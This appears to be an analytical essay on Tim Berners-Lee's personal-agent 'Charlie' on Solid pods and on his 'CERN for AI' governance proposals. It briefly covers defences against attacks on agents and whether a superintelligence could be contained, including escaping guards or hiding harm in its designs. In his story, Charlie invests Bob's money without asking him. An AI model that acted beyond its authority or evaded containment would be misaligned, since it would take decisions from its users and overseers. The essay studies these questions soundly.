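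Bruce Schneier, a security expert who joined Inrupt in 2019, writes in *Privacy for Agentic AI* that a useful assistant needs as much trust as people now place in their email provider or smartphone, and that Inrupt is building protections in from the beginning. One common defense against attacks is to have a separate program with no access to private data read web pages. Another is to give the agent only what it needs for the task. Both make an attack less harmful, but they conflict with the 2017 idea that Bob should let Charlie see everything.

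Charlie can also ask permission before it sends anything. But after many requests, Bob may start clicking "yes" without reading, as people do with cookie notices. Berners-Lee told Patel that Europe's cookie law was badly written and should have allowed many cookies without a pop-up. It would make sense for Charlie to ask only about the most important decisions. In the story, Charlie asks Bob to approve the groceries but has already put some of Bob's money into a start-up, mainly to give him something in common with his mother-in-law.

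### When loyalty harms someone else

In November 2025 Berners-Lee told an audience in Lisbon about an agent that works only for the individual. Web Summit's summary, *Hanging in the balance*, describes this as "unwavering loyalty". His own story shows why other people might object. Bob liked a dish at an Indian cafe, but the chef had never published the recipe. Bob's agent, Charlie, used the chef's dozen books as a training set and worked out how he would have made it. Bob gets the dish, but the chef may lose a customer. Patel had a similar complaint about AI companies.

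Charlie also knows what Bob's guests eat and what interests his mother-in-law, and none of them agreed to that. In his 2023 note, Berners-Lee accepts that a strong assistant would have to understand other people's private lives and that their data isn't simply available. He suggests that groups with a common interest, such as patients with the same disease, could agree to pool their data. He also describes a project that uses multi-party computation to let Uber drivers learn their average pay without any of them revealing their own. These are good ways to produce group statistics, but they don't settle whether Charlie may read an email from someone who never consented.

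Comparing Charlie to a doctor or lawyer is more helpful than promising unwavering loyalty, because professional duties have limits. A lawyer must not help a client commit fraud, and doctors in many countries have to report certain infectious diseases. If Bob is getting divorced and asks Charlie to help hide some of his income, a Charlie modeled on a good lawyer would refuse. But then someone other than Bob has to decide where the limits are and build them into the software, and the phrase "Charlie works for Bob" leaves that person out.

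Patel raised a broader harm, which he calls the "DoorDash Problem". If an AI agent orders a sandwich, the customer never deals with the delivery company DoorDash, and sandwich sellers may cut prices until they go out of business. Berners-Lee replied that an agent with records from several delivery services could give better advice, so a service that shared its records with the user's wallet would be more attractive. "Generally the markets find ways of arranging incentives," he said. He gave a reason why a company might cooperate but didn't explain how it would stay in business. His remark about markets is also hard to reconcile with his doubt, later in the interview, that market forces alone would get the big platforms to work together.

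### Who holds the pod?

Berners-Lee told Patel that the best outcome would be to keep all the data on the user's own device and run the AI model there too. Charlie would then not need to disguise anything for an outside model. In the design Inrupt described in 2026, however, a bank, government or phone company controls the vault, and another company's model answers the question. This compromise is understandable, because the strongest models need far more computing power than a phone has. But if Bob's vault is on his bank's servers, his data has left his device before he asks anything.

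Keeping a pod at home is awkward for a different reason. Solid identifies each person by a web address that other people's apps must be able to look up, but a home computer usually can't be reached from outside without a relay. A developer who described this problem on the Solid forum, in *A consumer personal-AI built on Solid*, got around it with a private network, which works for the developer's own apps but not for anyone else's.

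At VivaTech, Thompson asked why people who don't want to trust a platform with their data should trust Inrupt. Bruce replied that they wouldn't have to, because their bank would hold the data and Inrupt can't see it. "You trust your bank. You have to — they've got your money," he said. That's a fair point, but a bank that can refund stolen money can't make a leaked medical history private again. A bank that also sells life insurance would have an obvious reason to want to see that history. Berners-Lee had already acknowledged to Patel that a pod's owner still has to trust its host.

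Patel doubted that people want the extra control. Apple lets them keep their passwords out of its cloud, he said, but people forget them and then go to an Apple Store demanding a reset. Berners-Lee agreed that they want "somebody in the cloud" to do this for them, but wanted it done with open protocols.

Inrupt points to a Pew survey in which 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Patel argued that such answers don't predict what people do. Offering Charlie through banks may be a sensible response, since customers could get it as part of a service they already use and wouldn't have to go looking for privacy. But they would also be less likely to think about who controls it.

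### What exists so far

The largest project is in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Deccan Herald's 2024 column *Tim Berners-Lee wants the internet back* said the region was rolling out pods to 7 million people, roughly its whole population. That figure is the number of people the system is meant for, not the number who use it. In December 2024 Berners-Lee wrote that Flanders was using the pods for only "a limited number of things". He added that nobody was running a pod service like Dropbox for the general public, and that many of the open-source Solid apps needed maintenance.

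The BBC project was smaller. Inrupt gave data wallets to people who logged in, and used the wallets for a watch party, in which people watch a program together online. Berners-Lee told Patel that this demonstration worked with real people.

Visa has gone further into AI agents, working with Inrupt. By May 2025, the two companies had worked together for more than two years and completed a proof of concept, according to an Inrupt announcement that Schneier quoted. They were setting up a test environment where shops, banks and AI companies could try Inrupt's wallets. Berners-Lee told Patel that a payment company could record what an agent buys and let the user see the record. These accounts don't show whether shoppers are using the wallets.

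Inrupt's statements about Charlie are hard to reconcile. Bruce wrote in April 2025 that the company had once expected Charlie to take twenty years, but had now built the "safe and personal" foundations. Inrupt (2026) said in January that Charlie was "here now" and that leading organizations were already implementing the approach. In June, after the London festival, the company wrote that "Charlie is coming". It may have meant the wallet technology in January and the assistant itself in June, but a reader of the January announcement would have expected something to try.

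In a forum discussion, *Maintaining LLM conversations in Solid*, one member had heard Inrupt talk about a working Charlie but had not seen how it worked. The same member doubted that Inrupt's wallets were really Solid, but acknowledged that others might disagree. If the doubt is justified, Bob may not be able to take his data to another provider, which the open protocol is supposed to allow.

Berners-Lee had told Patel that Solid would open to the public in a "year or so", a period that ended in November 2026. In its July announcement, Inrupt was still looking for organizations to release Charlie, and its product page offers a newsletter and early-tester sign-up. By December 2026 there were server software, demonstrations, and government and company projects, but ordinary people apparently still could not use Charlie.

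## What would his CERN for AI do, and how does he want AI governed?

Charlie would protect individuals, but for AI as a whole, Berners-Lee wants an international institution like CERN. Since 2025 he has described it in several ways that would need different powers and very different amounts of money.

### One name for several jobs

In September 2025 Berners-Lee wrote in the Guardian that it was hard to imagine a big technology company sharing the web for no commercial reward, as CERN had let him do. He therefore wanted a "Cern-like not-for-profit body" to drive international AI research (quoted in Downes, 2025). In the essay for his publisher, he gives it a narrower purpose, AI safety. It would be "a neutral ground" where leading researchers build guardrails and keep the goals of powerful systems in line with humanity's.

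By January 2026, Berners-Lee wanted top scientists at his CERN for AI to "see whether they can make a super intelligence" and to contain it if they succeeded, according to his comments to the Guardian, quoted by PC Gamer. He also complained to Patel in November 2025 and to AFP in June 2026 that AI has no equivalent of W3C.

Together, these statements call for someone to do research that everyone can use, test AI systems for safety, build a superintelligence under containment, and set technical standards. One institution would struggle to do all four. If it built its own models, it would compete with the companies whose models it tested. It also could not both keep a superintelligence contained and give it away, as CERN gave away the web.

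He may not think of these as separate plans. In his Decoder interview with The Verge, he said an international laboratory could "optimize" the development of AI and also "build containers around it", though he presented this as other people's suggestion.

### What CERN and W3C can do

CERN and W3C differ in almost every relevant way. The figures below come from a CERN brochure, CERN's list of contributions for 2026, and W3C's *Who we are* and *Membership Fees*.

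| | CERN | W3C |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About two dozen states, under a treaty | More than 330 companies and other organizations |
| Money | About 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year; France pays 160 million and Estonia 2 million | Mainly yearly fees, such as $1,905 for a small Indian company and €59,500 for a large French one |
| Who decides | A council of delegates from the states | The members, with about 50 staff to help them |
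| What it can do | Build and run machines that one country could not afford | Recommend standards, which companies may ignore |

CERN's model suits research and building, because both may need one very expensive machine. W3C could not afford one, since it would take in only about €20 million a year even if 330 members all paid the French rate. W3C's model suits standards, which need agreement more than money.

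Neither CERN nor W3C is a suitable model for safety testing. CERN runs its own experiments and has no right to inspect anyone else's, and W3C cannot make a company show it anything. A tester needs the company's consent or a law that requires access.

W3C's record is also a poor guide to whether AI companies would accept limits. Berners-Lee recalled at the Talent Arena conference in Barcelona in March 2026 that Netscape and Microsoft agreed on shared standards because both stood to gain, according to Nextgov's *The man who built the web wants to fix it* (2026). Suppose each browser maker earns 10 if they use the same HTML and 3 if they use different versions. Neither would gain by switching to a different version while the other sticks to the standard.

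Now suppose two AI companies each earn 8 if both hold back a risky model and 4 if both release one. If only one releases, it earns 10 and its rival earns 1. Each company does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and each earns 4. An agreement made at a W3C meeting would not change that unless somebody could punish a company that broke it.

### Would the companies join?

Patel asked Berners-Lee whether he could get the leaders of the AI companies into a room and persuade them to behave or accept limits on what their systems can do. "It's really hard. I don't see it happening," he replied. He suggested starting with people who had already expressed concern, such as Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and bringing them together in a non-profit funded by governments or philanthropists. He still thought it would be "a very tough job" to get most of the companies to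 slow down.

Hassabis is interested in a CERN for AI, but he wants worldwide agreement, which makes it difficult to start small. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed to one. He said he thought so, and described an international CERN where the best minds would take the final steps to human-level AI together, with help from philosophers, economists and social scientists. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

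Wright pointed out that this was easy to say, since nobody expects all the competitors to agree soon. A joint laboratory would require less of Hassabis than a pause, because Google could send researchers and keep developing its own models. But then the laboratory would not slow anyone down.

### A European blueprint

In *Building CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimates that such a laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centers (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). Its average yearly spending would be roughly seven or eight times CERN's annual budget. The laboratory would study how to make AI reliable, turn the best ideas into advanced general-purpose systems, develop uses for them and work on hardware.

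Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, had objected to Berners-Lee's comparison on grounds of cost. He wrote that the web needed a few salaries and an internet that already existed, whereas AI "takes a few more resources". The blueprint's large budget supports his point, and even that looks small next to the $80 billion Microsoft planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025. The chips last only about four years, so the members would then have to pay for new ones.

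Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the richest developer will not necessarily win. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that did well with relatively little money, and argue that new training methods have given newcomers an opening. But *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, published by their own think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, estimates that the laboratory would probably need about 200,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB200 chips to compete with the leading companies by 2026.

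Downes's objection is strongest against a laboratory that tries to keep up with those companies. Standards cost much less to develop, and a safety institute can study models that others have paid to train, if it can get access to them.

The founding members would be the EU countries and their partners in the European Economic Area, plus the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and could use the most sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and have more limited access. Petropoulos and colleagues want the UK and Canada in partly because both already have well-resourced AI safety institutes. Those institutes weaken Berners-Lee's claim in January 2026 that, without a CERN for AI, he could see no way for scientists to decide whether an AI system is safe.

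The United States and China are not on the list of founders. The plan is meant to make Europe richer and more secure and to make AI trustworthy, and the laboratory would sell companies licenses to some of its models. Berners-Lee wrote that containment cannot come from "a competitive arms race between companies or nations". A European laboratory might do excellent safety research, but it would also be a new competitor in that race, and American and Chinese researchers would have little reason to see it as neutral.

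Petropoulos and colleagues even reject CERN's legal form, because a treaty would take years. They prefer a joint undertaking, a type of EU partnership that can include companies and countries outside the EU. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, used this form and was operating 10 months after the proposal. It then had trouble hiring, and in 2023 it had only 36 staff. An AI laboratory would have to compete with AI companies for staff, so they insist it must be free to pay competitive salaries.

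### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

Even if guards kept a superintelligence off the network and resisted its arguments, it would be useless unless people acted on its answers, and acting on more of them would make it less contained. If scientists asked it to design a drug, for example, they would have to make the drug and give it to patients, and they might not understand the design well enough to notice something harmful in it.

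Secrecy is a further problem, because a laboratory that published its method for building a superintelligence would help others build one without the containment. But Berners-Lee told the Talent Arena audience that AI should be developed "in an open and collaborative way", according to Mobile World Capital Barcelona's *Social networks should be designed without the intention of fostering addiction*. (The organizer gives two versions of how the sentence ended, so the wording is approximate.) CERN's founding convention also requires it to make its results generally available.

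Petropoulos and colleagues accept that their laboratory could not be fully open. They would restrict sensitive work to trusted countries and let the laboratory expel a member for passing on technology without permission. These restrictions are sensible, but they give up the openness that let Berners-Lee release the web.

PC Gamer found it ironic that Berners-Lee wants to decentralize the web but control AI much more closely. He could fairly answer that AI needs different rules because an uncontrolled superintelligence might harm everyone, while a bad website harms the people who visit it. But he also told Patel that a centralized monopoly at any level is bad for the web, and a laboratory with the only superintelligence would have more power than any browser company. In the essay and the Decoder interview, he does not say who would decide how that superintelligence was used. Petropoulos and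 colleagues would have the member countries decide, through a board of their representatives.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, thinks nobody should build such a system. In a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, Browne (2026) argues that a technology beyond human control would be bad for every country, whoever built it, so governments should be able to agree on a ban. His argument applies to the laboratory Berners-Lee described in January, because its scientists would be trying to create the hazard they were supposed to contain.

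The best reply is that companies are trying to build a superintelligence anyway, so it would be safer if the first one appeared in a laboratory designed to contain it. But the laboratory would have to build one before the companies did, which would speed up the race, or governments would have to stop the companies with a ban much like Browne's that exempted one laboratory. The version in Berners-Lee's essay avoids this difficulty because researchers can work on guardrails without trying to build a superintelligence.

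### Does AI really have no W3C?

*AI & the Web*, a W3C staff report by Hazaël-Massieux from early 2024, suggested standards for labeling AI-generated content and for helping publishers and AI companies agree on terms for using web pages. It also described work on running models inside the browser, so that personal data can stay on the user's device.

These were ideas for discussion, and the members of W3C, which Berners-Lee founded, had not endorsed them. They had not agreed on his own project, Solid, either. Supporters proposed a W3C working group for it in late 2023, but members still had not reached consensus on the group's charter when Hazaël-Massieux wrote.

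AI models are also harder to standardize than HTML. A standard usually describes exactly what a program should do, so that testers can check whether each product does it. They can check that every browser turns the same tag into a heading, but they have no single correct result to check a language model against, because two models can give different good answers to the same question.

Connections between AI systems are easier to standardize, and companies have started to do so outside W3C. In June 2025 the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects, took over Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a common way for AI agents to pass tasks to each other. That December it announced the Agentic AI Foundation, with Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block as founders. The new foundation's projects include the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created to connect models to outside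 data and software.

By June 2026, competitors were collaborating on agent protocols for the reason Berners-Lee had given the browser makers, that their products would be worth more if they worked together. So he was too sweeping when he told AFP that month, in an interview published by New Vision, that AI developers were missing the benefits of collaboration. But these protocols only govern how agents connect, and don't limit how powerful a model may become.

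### The laws he wants

He is much more specific about social media than about AI. In November 2024 he told Euronews that companies could make their platforms less toxic by changing their algorithms, a change Davies (2024) described as "a simple coding tweak". In a Financial Times article that The Media Leader summarized, he called regulation a last resort that had become necessary because the industry had failed to act.

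By September 2025, Berners-Lee wanted addictive social media algorithms banned. In STV News' *Addictive algorithms should be illegal, says inventor of the world wide web*, he said he would let companies run social media platforms, but "the only thing you can't do is make them addictive". When the interviewer asked whether anyone could enforce that, he answered, "Well, you have to tell them it's illegal."

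A court would need more than that. It could not just count hours, because people also spend hours reading Wikipedia. A regulator could inspect what the platform trains its software to maximize and forbid training it to maximize time spent there, but the company might then maximize daily visits instead, with much the same result. In Barcelona, Berners-Lee compared Pinterest with TikTok and said one was "much more addictive". The example is useful, but it would not tell a regulator how addictive a platform may be.

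Catalan News' *Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee backs social media ban for under-16s* (2026) reported that at that event he also endorsed a ban for children. In January he had told the Guardian that he was waiting to see how Australia's ban worked. He may have changed his mind after visiting Australia, but Catalan News quotes no outright endorsement from him. The closest is his comment that some children there found it "quite comforting" to play with friends without their phones.

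Lawmakers were slowly moving toward his position. At the end of March 2026 the EU had not yet produced a first draft of its Digital Fairness Act, and platforms faced lawsuits in the United States over addictive design, according to Lewis Silkin's *The move to combat addictive design features signals increased liability* (2026).

He also supports interoperability rules, which would require one company's product to work with another's, because he does not expect markets to give users control of their data. Podcasts already work this way, since he can play any of them in a generic app. He mentioned to Patel that the historian Yuval Noah Harari had suggested such regulations. Apple, for example, could synchronize passwords through an open protocol, which would let people choose another company to store them. The protocol Berners-Lee named was Solid, so a law that required it would create customers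 for Inrupt. Lawmakers could avoid this by accepting any open standard that serves the same purpose.

He told STV News that something like a doctor's Hippocratic oath was important for AI and that "you can even legislate it". But when Patel asked whether European regulation could hold AI companies in check, he said it was very hard to predict, and that regulators might be dealing with jobs in one industry one moment and superintelligence the next.

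The Next Web reported in December 2026 that the EU's AI Act had, since August, let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore impose limits in Europe that Berners-Lee did not expect the companies to accept voluntarily.
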